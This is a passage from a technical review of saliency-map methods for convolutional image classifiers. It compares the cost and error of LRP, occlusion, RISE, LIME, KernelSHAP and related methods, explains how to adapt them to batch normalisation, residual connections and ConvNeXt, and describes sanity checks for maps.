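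LRP takes somewhat more computation, since most rules need new sums at every layer, such as the total of the positive contributions alone. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, estimates that it takes about as long as three forward passes. The running time also depends on the software. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports only that LRP takes at most ten times the original computation. In *From Classification to Segmentation with Explainable AI* (2023), a study of crack detection, LRP and DeepLIFT took about a second per image and Gradient×Input a quarter of a second. Integrated gradients was the slowest method in that study because it ran a forward and a backward pass at each of 50 steps.

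Once the prediction is made, VisualBackProp needs far less computation than another forward pass, because it only averages, enlarges and multiplies feature maps. For the wider of the two steering networks in *VisualBackProp*, the layer sizes imply about 784 million multiplications for a prediction and about 6 million additions and multiplications for the map. *VisualBackProp* reports times of 2.0 milliseconds for this map and 24.6 milliseconds for LRP, measured on a GeForce GTX 970M laptop graphics card.

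That comparison leaves out the most obvious alternative, an ordinary gradient pass. In a ReLU network, Gradient×Input gives the same map as LRP-0, and standard software computes it without special rules. The comparison also covers only one LRP implementation and reports the gain in speed but not the loss in accuracy. At 30 frames per second, a system has 33 milliseconds per frame, so even the slower method would fit, but it would leave less than 9 milliseconds for everything else.

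Layer-wise methods need more memory than a plain prediction because the backward pass uses values from the forward pass. For VGG-16, the 13.6 million ReLU outputs take up 54 MB per image at four bytes each. VisualBackProp can keep just one averaged grid per layer, or about 127,000 numbers instead of 4.7 million in the steering network. The extra memory needed for a backward pass grows with the size of the model. For a vision-language model with three billion parameters, *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* reports 27.1 GB for a gradient-based activation map (16.0 GB in a memory-saving version) and 7.2 GB for a search that uses only forward passes.

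Layer-wise methods lose some of their advantage when a user wants maps for many classes. Each backward pass produces a map for one output, so mapping all thousand ImageNet classes takes a thousand passes. Most perturbation methods can produce all these maps from the same set of forward passes, because each pass on an altered image gives all thousand logits.

### Occlusion

The main perturbation methods differ in what each run tests. These are typical counts for one image of 224 by 224 pixels:

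| Method | What each run tests | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (32-pixel patch, steps of 8) | One position of a plain patch | 625 |
| LIME | A random set of regions removed | 1,000 |
| RISE | A random soft mask over the image | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Optimised masks | One small improvement to a mask | 19,200 |
| Score-CAM on VGG-16 | One feature map used as a mask | 512 |
| Ablation-CAM on VGG-16 | One feature map set to zero | 512, through the head only |

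Occlusion covers part of the image with a patch and records how far the class's score falls. A 32-pixel patch that moves 8 pixels at a time over a 224 × 224 image has (224 − 32)/8 + 1 = 25 positions in each direction, so the network runs 625 times. Fleuret uses steps of two pixels in his lecture slides *Visualizing the processing in the input*, which would take 9,409 runs with the same patch and image size.

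Doubling the image's width and height raises the number of runs to 2,809 for the same patch and step, and each run takes about four times as much computation. The total computation grows 18-fold, compared with fourfold for a layer-wise map.

Occlusion measures the effect of removing a patch with no approximation error, although the result depends on what replaces the patch. Converting patch scores to pixel scores introduces errors. With the settings above, most pixels lie under 16 patches, so a single decisive pixel would show up as a blob 56 pixels wide.

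### Random masks and their sampling error

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced, covers many parts of the image at once. It fills a seven-by-seven grid with ones and zeros at random, stretches the grid smoothly over the image, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it. After $N$ such masks, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$s_i=\frac{1}{pN}\sum_{m=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_m)\,M_{m,i},$$

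where $M_{m,i}$ is the value of mask $m$ at the pixel, $p$ is the probability of a one (usually 0.5), and $f$ is the probability of the class. If the masks contain only ones and zeros, this estimates the average output over all masks that keep the pixel.

Suppose each mask keeps or removes the two lit pixels of the small network from the first section independently, each with probability 1/2. The output is the logit, which is 7 with both pixels, 5 with the brighter one alone, and −1 otherwise. The brighter pixel scores (7 + 5)/2 = 6 and the dimmer one (7 − 1)/2 = 3. A pixel with no influence scores 2.5, the average over all masks, so a score of zero on a RISE map does not indicate a lack of influence. Subtracting the average output over the masks that remove a pixel from its score gives 7 and 1, which are the Shapley values here. With more than two pixels, the two quantities generally differ.

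Because RISE samples only some of the possible masks, its scores contain random error. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the output over masks that keep the pixel. For masks of ones and zeros, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+(1-p)\,\mu^2}{pN}}.$$

With $p=0.5$, $\mu=0.4$ and $\sigma=0.3$, the error is 0.018 for 1,000 masks, 0.009 for 4,000 and 0.007 for 8,000. Halving the error takes four times as many masks. The formula divides by the expected number of masks that keep the pixel. Dividing by the actual number instead removes the term with $\mu$ and lowers the error at 4,000 masks to 0.007.

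A reader can estimate the noise in a real map by making it twice with independent masks and correlating the results. If the noise variance falls as $1/N$, the correlation is $N/(N+c)$ for a constant $c$. *GeoXplain* (2026) ran this test on a weather model and found an average correlation of about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. Solving for $c$ with the lower figure gives about 500, and the formula then predicts 0.67 for 1,024 masks, close to the measured 0.68. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.95 would take about 9,500 masks.

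The location of the peak stabilizes with fewer masks than the rest of the map. In *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022), the peak of a RISE map fell on the object 75.9% of the time with 100 masks, 85.3% with 1,000 and 86.6% with 4,000.

Some images need far more masks than the usual settings provide. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, made three maps for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using 32,768 masks per map. The three maps were close enough to count as converged for only 389 photographs. That number depends on their threshold, which they set at the most common distance between maps and checked by eye. Keeping 10% of the grid instead of 50% made the maps for one goldfish image converge, so the best setting varies with the image.

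### Regression on removed regions

LIME first divides the image into superpixels, which are connected regions of similar colour. It removes random sets of them, runs the network on each altered image and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which regions are present. Each coefficient is the score for its region. With 50 regions, LIME has to estimate only 50 coefficients and a constant, so 1,000 runs give more reliable estimates than they would with one coefficient per pixel. However, all pixels in a region get the same score, even if only some of them are relevant to the output.

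KernelSHAP fits the same kind of model but weights the sets so that the coefficients converge to Shapley values. For $n$ regions, a set $S$ that is neither empty nor complete gets the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

and the fit must match the output exactly for the full image and the baseline. Very small and very large sets get the most weight, because they show most clearly what a region does alone and what is lost without it. Using every set would give the exact Shapley values, but 50 regions have about 10¹⁵ sets.

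*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) found, on tabular data, that nearly all of the error comes from the random choice of sets and that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples. Running each set together with its complement reduces the error further, because if a set contains most of the important regions, its complement contains few, and the two deviations partly cancel.

### Optimised masks and feature-map weights

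In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi search for the best mask instead of sampling masks. They fix the mask's area, for example at 10% of the image, blur everything outside it and adjust its shape to maximize the class's logit. They repeat this for six areas and use the smallest mask that restores the original logit as the explanation. Each adjustment follows the gradient, which requires a forward and a backward pass, so 1,600 adjustments for each area take 19,200 passes in total.

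An optimised mask shows which part of the image is enough for the prediction, but other parts may be enough too. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) trained a small network to produce masks of any requested area and found that different starting weights could give plausible masks that did not overlap. A single mask is therefore weak evidence that the convolutional network did not use the rest of the image.

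Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM rerun the network only to choose the weight of each feature map in a class activation map. Score-CAM stretches a feature map over the image, uses it as a mask and bases the weight on the resulting class score. Ablation-CAM sets the feature map to zero and measures the relative drop in the class's score, so it has to rerun only the layers above. If the head consists of global average pooling and one linear layer, no rerun is needed, because the drop in the logit is the feature map's average times its weight in the linear layer. The 512 runs made little difference in the previous section's dead-zone test.

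### What the extra passes buy

Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The deletion score is the average probability of the class as pixels are removed, most important first, so lower is better. The insertion score is the average as pixels are restored to a blurred image in the same order, so higher is better.

| Method | Passes | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
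| Grad-CAM | About 2 | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion (64-pixel patch, steps of 8) | 441 | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE is clearly the best, but occlusion does worse than Grad-CAM on both measures despite taking about 200 times as many passes. A 64-pixel patch is probably too coarse to rank individual pixels. The test also favours RISE somewhat, because both RISE and the test work by hiding parts of the image.

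More computation does not guarantee better localisation. Fong and colleagues checked whether the peak of each map fell on the labelled object in PASCAL VOC photographs. On VGG-16, their perturbation masks succeeded in 88.7% of cases and Grad-CAM in 86.6%. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM did better, with 90.4% against 86.3% for the masks.

Perturbation also has an advantage when only the developer can see the network's weights. Brunke and colleagues, who worked at Volkswagen, give the example of a carmaker that has to validate a supplier's model. Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE work in this case, but layer-wise methods, optimised masks and Score-CAM do not.

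### Ways to narrow the gap

Running many altered images through a graphics card together is the simplest improvement, but it doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. In *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations*, Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou (2019) found that this batching made occlusion less than twice as fast.

A small patch leaves most of the image unchanged, so most values in the early feature maps also stay the same. The tool Krypton therefore stores the values for the original image and recomputes only the area that the patch can affect. This area grows from layer to layer. In VGG-16, a 16-pixel patch affects 0.8% of the positions at the end of the first block of convolutions, then 1.8%, 6% and 25% at the end of the next three blocks, and all of them by the end of the fifth. Because the early blocks account for much of the computation,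 Krypton produces the exact occlusion map with only about 15% of the multiplications that full recomputation needs.

| Network | Exact map, processor | Exact map, graphics card | Approximate map, processor | Approximate map, graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 5.4× | 3.9× | 34.5× | 16.0× |
| ResNet-18 | 2.1× | 1.6× | 14.8× | 6.2× |
| Inception-v3 | 1.5× | 0.7× | 8.0× | 4.5× |

These speed-ups are relative to batched occlusion. For Inception-v3 on a GPU, the exact version was slower than rerunning the whole network, because the model's many branches make the partial updates inefficient. Krypton also reduced peak GPU memory by up to 58%.

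The approximate versions stop the affected area from growing beyond a set fraction of each feature map. They also scan the image in large steps, then rescan the most promising places in small ones. The coarse scan can miss evidence much smaller than the patch. The figures in the table are for retinal scans, where the diseased area is usually small. On chest X-rays, where it can be large, the best speed-up fell from 34.5 to 13.8. Without any speed-up, a 16-pixel patch moving four pixels at a time requires about 2,700 full passes, so even at the highest speed-up the map requires the computation of about 80.

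*Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) uses a single gradient to estimate the drop each occlusion would cause, assuming that a small patch changes the input only slightly. With a black patch, the estimated drop is the sum of the Gradient×Input scores under it. This removes nearly all of the computation but reintroduces the error of Gradient×Input. For a patch over both lit pixels of the small network, the estimate is 11 and the true drop is 8.

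A learned estimator shifts computation from explanation to training. FastSHAP, for example, trains a second network to output Shapley values in one pass, by minimising KernelSHAP's regression error over many images and random sets of regions. This saves computation overall only if there are enough images to explain to offset the training. The second network may also be least reliable on unusual images, which are often the ones that need explaining. *DeepFaith* (2025) describes the same trade-off between long training and fast maps for a different kind of trained explainer. Among the older methods it timed on ImageNet, LRP took 8 to 18 milliseconds per image, integrated gradients 53 to 111 and occlusion 72 to 186. The gap between LRP and occlusion is much smaller than 625 passes would produce, probably because the occlusion used a coarser grid.

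Search methods look for the regions that restore the prediction fastest. Greedy search adds one region at a time and tries every remaining region at each step, which takes about 4,080 passes for an image with 64 regions. PhaseWin, a faster variant, takes between 1,500 and 1,900 on convolutional networks. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* starts the search from a promising set of regions instead of an empty image. It finds this set by testing coarse blocks alone and in pairs, or by sampling sets of a fixed size and gradually favouring regions that appear in the best sets.

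Using a sampled start saved greedy search 9% to 17% of its passes on two convolutional networks, after counting the passes needed to find the start. The effect on quality was mixed. For correctly classified images on ResNet-101, the sampled start improved the insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened the deletion score from 0.130 to 0.142.

A layer-wise map takes only two or three passes and could supply a starting set of regions, but a region it wrongly highlights could stay at the top of the final ranking. It is safer to remove the map's ten highest-scored regions one at a time and rerun the network each time, which takes ten passes and measures each region's effect directly. Ten more passes on regions chosen at random from the rest might find evidence that the map missed.

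### Matching the method to the budget

At one millisecond per pass, computing Gradient×Input maps for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images takes under two minutes, while RISE with 8,000 masks per image takes more than four and a half days. For a single disputed image, RISE takes eight seconds, so there is little reason to rely on a layer-wise map alone.

| Use | Affordable method | Passes per image | Error accepted in return |
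|---|---|---|---|
| Live video | VisualBackProp | Well under one beyond the prediction | The map ignores the weights and the head, so it cannot show which way a region pushed the output |
| Live video, if the map must depend on the output | HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer | At most one beyond the prediction | Coarse positions, and wrong scores where ReLUs in the head would switch |
| A large dataset | LRP with mixed rules or HiResCAM on every image, and occlusion on a random sample | 2 to 4, plus about 625 for each sampled image | Unknown errors on individual images, with a typical size estimated from the sample |
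| One contested case | Occlusion with several patch sizes, then KernelSHAP or RISE run twice with independent samples | 10,000 or more | Sampling error, which the two runs reveal, and dependence on what replaces the removed pixels |

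## Adapting the method to the architecture

The propagation rules described so far cover weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling, the only operations in VGG-16. Later convolutional networks add batch normalisation, skip connections and smoother activation functions. Applying the same rules to such a network usually still produces a map, but the map can leave out part of the logit, count part of it twice or assign part of it to the wrong pixel.

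### Biases, pooling and strides

With LRP-0, some software divides each bias's share of the score evenly among the pixels in the filter's patch, which leaves a faint halo. In the small network from the first section, this lowers the brightest pixel's score from 9 to 8.25 and the dimmer one's from 2 to 1.5. It also gives four black pixels scores between −0.25 and −0.75, only because they lie in the same patches. The map is clearer when the biases' share is left out and printed beside it as a number.

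Max pooling makes scores jump when the maximum moves to another position. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that this switch leaves the saliency map unchanged only if the window has no score to pass on, or if both positions would pass it to the pixels in the same way. Neighbouring positions in an early layer depend on nearly the same pixels, so the jump is small. But at the last pooling step of VGG-16, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart in the image, so the highlight can visibly move.

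Sharing the score in proportion to the values in the window removes the jump. If two positions hold the values 1 and 1.01, each gets about 0.5, close to the Shapley values of 0.50 and 0.51. For 1 and 3, the shares are 0.75 and 2.25, and the Shapley values are 0.5 and 2.5. However, the map becomes more diffuse, because positions without the largest value now also get a score.

Strides can leave a grid pattern in the saliency map. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every other pixel twice and the rest once. In two dimensions, pixels fall under one, two or four filter positions. If all units in the layer have the same score, the flat rule gives some pixels four times the score of others, as does the enlargement step in VisualBackProp. Dividing each pixel's score by the number of positions that cover it removes the pattern.

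That correction suits only methods that ignore the weights. In a Gradient×Input map, a grid pattern may reflect how the network uses its input, since pixels covered by more filter positions can have more influence on the output. Many ResNets contain an extreme case, a 1×1 convolution with a stride of two, which samples one position in four and skips the rest. Smoothing the map hides the pattern but doesn't change which positions the network uses.

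### Batch normalisation and folding

Batch normalisation rescales each feature map. During training it uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of images, and afterwards it uses stored values. If $u$ is the output of a convolution, $m$ the stored mean, $s$ the stored standard deviation, and $g$ and $t$ a learned scale and shift, the result is

$$y=g\,\frac{u-m}{s}+t.$$

With stored values, this is a linear function of $u$, so a convolution and the normalisation after it can be written as a single convolution. For $u=\sum_i w_ia_i+b$,

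$$y=\sum_i\frac{g\,w_i}{s}\,a_i+\frac{g\,(b-m)}{s}+t.$$

Folding replaces the two layers with this one. The network computes the same function before and after, but most propagation rules treat the two versions differently.

Take a unit with inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 1 and −3 and no bias, so $u=2-3=-1$. The normalisation has a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.5, a scale of −1 and a shift of 0, so $y=-2u+1=3$. A ReLU follows and leaves the 3 unchanged. In the folded version, the weights are −2 and 6 and the bias is 1, which gives −4 + 6 + 1 = 3. Here is how the score of 3 is split:

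| Rule and version | First input (value 2) | Second input (value 1) | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, separate or folded | −4 | 6 | 1 |
| LRP-0, normalisation skipped | −6 | 9 | 0 |
| z+, separate | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| z+, normalisation skipped | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| z+, folded | 0 | 2.57 | 0.43 |

The z+ rule credits opposite inputs in the separate and folded versions. Setting the first input to zero raises the output from 3 to 7, and setting the second to zero lowers it to 0, so the folded version is correct to credit the second. The separate version fails because the z+ rule credits inputs that raised $u$, but with a negative scale, a higher $u$ lowers the output. A positive scale cannot reverse the credit, but the two versions can still differ in how much credit they assign to the constants.

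Sundararajan and colleagues use the term "implementation invariance" for the requirement that two networks with the same outputs for all inputs should get the same map. Gradient×Input meets this requirement because a derivative depends only on the function the network computes. LRP-0 inherits the property from Gradient×Input in ReLU networks, provided the software treats normalisation as a weighted sum with its own bias rather than skipping it.

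Where a normalisation step directly follows a convolution, as in a standard ResNet, a simple remedy is to fold it into the convolution. The logits before and after folding should agree up to rounding, so comparing them makes mistakes easy to find. The network must also use its stored normalisation statistics, or the saliency map for one image will depend on the other images in the batch.

Other layer orders are less convenient. In the VisualBackProp steering network, normalisation follows the ReLU, so it has to be folded into the next convolution. This is exact except at the image border, where the padding zeros were never normalised. In a DenseNet, many later layers read the same feature map, each with its own normalisation, so they cannot all be folded into a single earlier convolution.

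Canonization rewrites a network as an equivalent one that suits the standard rules. *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization* (2022) tested it on VGG-16 and ResNet18 models with batch normalisation. Its measurements confirmed a benefit that earlier work had shown only through example maps.

Folding is impossible if the normalisation depends on the image itself. Some early networks used local renormalisation, which divides a unit's value by a quantity that grows with its neighbours' values:

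$$y_k=\frac{x_k}{\bigl(1+b\sum_i x_i^2\bigr)^c}.$$

*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways to pass scores back through a local renormalization layer. One skips the layer and passes the score to $x_k$. The other uses a Taylor expansion, which also gives the neighbours negative scores for suppressing the unit. With $b=c=1$ and two units of value 1, the output is 1/3. Skipping the layer gives the unit all of the 1/3 and its neighbour 0. The expansion, scaled to the same total, gives them 0.60 and −0.27. Removing the neighbour would raise the output by 0.17, so the expansion gives the neighbour's score the right sign but overstates the size of its effect.

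They then replaced pixels with random colours, starting with the highest-scored, and measured the area under the class-score curve, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the expansion lowered the area from 37.1 to 35.5 with LRP-ε and from 56.1 to 53.8 with the αβ rule (α = 2). On 5,000 ImageNet images, it lowered the area by 26.8 for ε = 0.01 and by 35.8 for ε = 1, but raised it by 8.5 for ε = 100, and it made almost no difference with the αβ rule. How a normalisation layer should be treated therefore depends on the rule used in the layers around it.

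### Skip connections

A residual block adds its input to the output of a few convolutions, so $y=x+F(x)$. The input reaches the sum through a skip connection, which has no weights. Gradient×Input needs no special treatment because the derivatives of the two branches add up, but LRP needs a rule for dividing the score of the sum between them.

Automatic differentiation, the software that computes derivatives, sends the same value down both branches of an addition. This is correct for a derivative, but a score should be split between the branches so that the total is preserved. If an LRP program relies on this software and changes only the convolutions, each branch receives the full score and the total can double at every block. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, so the total could grow by a factor of up to 65,536. In 2024, Otsuki and colleagues worked out a suitable split for ResNets.

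These are the shares of a score of 1 under four rules, for three pairs of values entering the sum:

| Rule | 3 and −1 | 5 and −4.9 | −1 and −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy to both branches | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| In proportion to signed value (LRP-0) | 1.5, −0.5 | 50, −49 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| Positive values only (z+) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| In proportion to absolute value | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.33, 0.67 |

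The signed split matches the network's arithmetic but becomes unstable when the branches nearly cancel. The absolute split is stable but gives a positive share to a branch that lowered the sum. The z+ rule works if at least one branch value is positive, which is always true for an active sum in a standard ResNet because a ReLU follows each sum. If both values are negative, the rule cannot assign the score to either branch.

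In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) tried to avoid dividing by small values. Their rule multiplies a unit's score by each input's contribution and divides by the number of inputs instead of the sum of the contributions. The scores therefore add up to the output only up to a constant factor. Apart from such constants, the rule is equivalent to LRP-ε with a very large ε, so strongly active routes gain weight at every layer. The method still divides by values that can be small, but only at skip connections. This is probably because the convolutional branch multiplies its scores more often than the skip connection does, so the two branches need rescaling before they can be compared.

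VisualBackProp ignores the split. Bisla and Choromanska's version treats each residual block as one layer, using the feature maps at the block's output and enlarging the saliency map once per block. This is easy to program, but the skip connection carries much of the same activation from block to block, and the method multiplies it in each time. If two positions have average activations of 2 and 1, adding three blocks whose convolutions output zero leaves the network's function unchanged but raises the ratio between their scores from 2:1 to 16:1, apart from some smoothing. The effect is weaker in real blocks, which do change their input, but the method will still tend to exaggerate the strongest positions in a deep ResNet. Using only the last block at each resolution would reduce the repetition.

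### The head and how it was trained

Unlike a head with global average pooling, a dense head has a separate weight for each spatial position. The same object can therefore get a different map after moving to another part of the image, even if the prediction hardly changes. Shifting the image by the network's total stride, which is 32 pixels in VGG-16 and ResNet-50, shows how strong this effect is. With average pooling, the map should shift by the same distance, except near the borders. With a dense head, any difference beyond this shift shows how much the scores depend on position.

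Gairola and colleagues found in *How to Probe* (2025) that the way the last layer is trained also changes the maps that attribution methods produce. One cause is that softmax leaves part of each logit arbitrary, which also affects class activation maps. Adding the same amount $c$ to the weight of one feature, say fur, in every class changes each class's map but not the softmax probabilities.

The usual loss for classifiers, softmax cross-entropy, depends only on the probabilities, so the starting weights and any penalty on large weights determine $c$. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so the "cat" logit has to be low for dogs whatever the "dog" logit is. If the amount of fur varies between images, a large positive $c$ would raise the "cat" logit for furry dogs, and the loss would penalise that.

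Retraining only the last layer with binary cross-entropy takes little computation, because the convolutional layers stay fixed. But the resulting map explains a slightly different classifier, so the retrained network's accuracy and predictions need to be compared with the original's. If the original network must stay unchanged, subtracting one class's map from another's cancels $c$.

### ConvNeXt

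ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with several design choices taken from transformers. Its smallest standard version, ConvNeXt-Tiny, classifies 82.5% of ImageNet images correctly with 28.6 million parameters, compared with 71.6% and 138.4 million for VGG-16. Each block filters every feature map separately with a seven-by-seven kernel, then applies layer normalisation, a weighted sum, a GELU activation and a second weighted sum, and adds the result to its input. Several of these steps violate assumptions behind the standard rules.

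GELU is a smooth version of the ReLU, $\mathrm{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Because GELU is smooth, its slope generally differs from its ratio of output to input, so LRP-0 no longer equals Gradient×Input. At $z=1$, the ratio is 0.84 and the slope is 1.08. At $z=-1$, the ratio is 0.16 and the slope is −0.08, so the two methods give opposite signs.

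Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the values at one position, across all feature maps, and divides by their standard deviation. Unlike batch normalisation, it computes both from the current image, so nobody can fold it away. It also makes Gradient×Input scores cancel. Multiplying all the inputs by a positive constant leaves the normalised values unchanged (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), so

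$$f(\alpha x)=f(x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=0.$$

For example, layer normalisation turns the values 1, 2 and 3 into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. For the third output, Gradient×Input gives the three inputs scores of 0.20, −0.82 and 0.61, which add up to zero. Holding the standard deviation constant makes the layer linear and gives scores of −0.41, −0.82 and 2.45, which add up to 1.22. These scores account for the whole output but leave out each input's influence through the standard deviation.

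In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in vision transformers that reduce resolution in stages, as convolutional networks do. When they extended an existing LRP method to five such networks, using plain gradients where it had no rule, the total score either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several-fold. The maps still located objects well, because a map that sums to zero still has a highest point. Since a map that locates objects well is no evidence that the rules fit the architecture, it is worth printing the total score after every block.

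The remedy uses separate rules for four kinds of operation: linear maps, products of two computed values, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements. A strided convolution counts as a linear map applied to a list of neighbouring values, and cutting an image into windows counts as a rearrangement. The guarantee does not cover MobileViT, which mixes convolutions with attention and normalises across the whole image, because it falls outside the four kinds.

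Gibaru and Nyiri measured the effects on ConvNeXt-Tiny itself, using 200 photographs and holding the standard deviations constant. The z+ rule lost a median of 45% of the logit. The losses occurred at residual sums where both branches were negative, as in the last column of the table above. Splitting the score among the negative contributions when there were no positive ones prevented these losses. With the same fix, the αβ rule with α = 2 also conserved the total, but its positive and negative scores grew until their absolute values summed to 21 times the logit.

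LRP-0 and Gradient×Input gave almost unrelated maps, with a rank correlation of 0.12. On the patch-blurring test, where higher is better, LRP-0 scored 0.216 and Gradient×Input 0.063. LRP-0 was barely better than chance on VGG-16, so its usefulness depends heavily on the architecture.

An activity-based rule scored highest on ConvNeXt-Tiny, with 0.249 against 0.216 for the repaired z+ rule. It sets α separately for each unit, as the unit's value divided by the largest value in its layer. The more active a unit is, the more of its score goes to its positive contributions rather than its negative ones. In another test, Gibaru and Nyiri kept only the 10% highest-scored pixels and blurred the rest. The network still recognised the class in 47% of photographs with the activity-based rule and in 41% with the repaired z+ rule. A variant that rescales the values in each layer to the range from 0 to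 1 reached 53%. On VGG-16, the activity-based rule scored slightly below z+, with 0.419 against 0.431, so the ranking of rules on one network doesn't reliably predict their ranking on another.

### Rules for operations instead of layers

Writing a new rule for every new kind of layer takes a lot of work. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) instead attach rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Deep learning software already records these operations in a graph to compute derivatives. Their method, DynamicLRP, goes backward through the graph and applies one of 47 rules at each step, without changing the network.

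The main difficulty is that the graph stores only what the derivatives require. The derivative of $a+b$ is 1 with respect to each term, so the software doesn't keep $a$ or $b$, but LRP needs them to split the score. DynamicLRP postpones the split, continues down the graph until it finds a stored value, and recomputes the missing terms from there. It then splits the score in proportion to the terms' absolute values. A residual connection can block this search because each of its two routes may be waiting for the other. The program detects the deadlock and lets the search continue without waiting.

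In 15 networks for images, text and sound, the rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 operations, or 99.92%. All 339 operations in ResNet-50 had a rule, as did all 1,526 in a version of EfficientNetV2, another convolutional network. Coverage means only that the program can finish a map, and doesn't measure the map's error. Because the rules are attached to operations, the map still depends on how the developer wrote the network, so separate and folded batch normalisation can give different maps.

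The evidence on map quality for convolutional networks comes from VGG-16, which has no skip connections or batch normalisation and so tests few of the difficult cases. Lee and Millan Arias used a blurring test like Gibaru and Nyiri's, but with individual pixels instead of patches:

| Method | Area between the curves | Iterations per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicLRP | 1.77 | 21.8 | 2.3 GB |
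| LRP in Zennit, an existing library | 1.69 | 29.4 | 1.4 GB |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 1.50 | 8.9 | 0.9 GB |
| Plain gradient | 0.73 | 156.8 | 0.9 GB |
| Random scores | 0.00 | | |

DynamicLRP's small lead over Zennit comes entirely from the low-scored pixels, which it was better at identifying as unimportant. Blurring the high-scored pixels had a slightly larger effect with Zennit's map. For a plain network like VGG-16, DynamicLRP's advantage is mostly convenience, and it uses more memory and has a slower pass. It is more attractive for a network that no existing library supports, as long as the user checks the total score and tests some of the highlighted regions by removing them.

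### Networks built to be explained

Another option is to choose an architecture for which a simple map is exact. Heads with average pooling and one linear layer, and networks without biases, are two such designs that have already appeared. Each usually lowers accuracy by no more than about two percentage points.

B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, change every weighted sum. A B-cos unit has a weight vector $w$ of length 1 and no bias, and it computes

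$$h(x)=|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\;w\cdot x.$$

The cosine is 1 if the input points in the same direction as the weights and 0 if it is perpendicular to them. With $B=1$, the unit is an ordinary weighted sum. With $B=2$, an input that only partly matches the weights produces a weaker output than it would with $B=1$. The unit therefore produces large outputs only if training aligns its weights with patterns that occur in the images.

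For any one image, the cosine factor is a fixed number, and multiplying it into the weights makes the unit linear. A network of such units therefore multiplies the image by a single matrix that depends on the image. Each pixel's score is its value times its entry in that matrix, and the scores add up exactly to the logit if the head adds no constant. The networks also receive each colour value $v$ together with $1-v$, so a black pixel has a nonzero input and can get a nonzero score.

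Böhle and colleagues reported ImageNet accuracy similar to that of the standard networks they converted. The larger drawback for most users is that the network has to be built and trained this way, so the method cannot explain an ordinary network already in use.

The scores also don't measure how much the output would change if an input value were removed. With $B=2$, an input of (3, 4) and weights of (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The explanation attributes all of this to the first value. The second value scores zero, but setting it to zero would raise the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. The score omits this increase of 1.2 because the explanation holds the cosine factor constant.

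## Detecting maps that ignore the class or the trained weights

A layer-wise map can conserve the logit and fit the architecture but still look the same for every class. VisualBackProp produces such maps by design. Several better-known methods produce nearly the same map for every class, even though they start from the logit of a single class. Two checks can detect this problem without a known correct map.

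### The two checks

The class check takes two backward passes:

1. Choose an image with two objects of clearly different classes, such as a dog and a cat.
2. Compute a map for each class from its logit, and keep the signs of the scores.
3. Compare the two maps, for example by rank correlation. A value near 1 means that the map barely depends on the class.

Two breeds of dog would be a poor choice, because their maps may be similar for good reasons.

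The second check comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and tests whether a map depends on what the network has learned:

1. Compute the map for one class with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random ones and compute the map for the same class again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
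4. Return to the trained network and randomise each layer on its own.
5. Plot the similarity to the original map against the layer.

If the map stays the same while the outputs become meaningless, it cannot explain those outputs. The fourth step shows which layers do not affect the map.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the check on Inception v3, a deep ImageNet network, and on smaller networks. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps did not, even when every layer was randomized. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the code had exaggerated the guided backpropagation result by keeping the maps identical when early layers changed. They still found guided backpropagation insensitive to the later layers.

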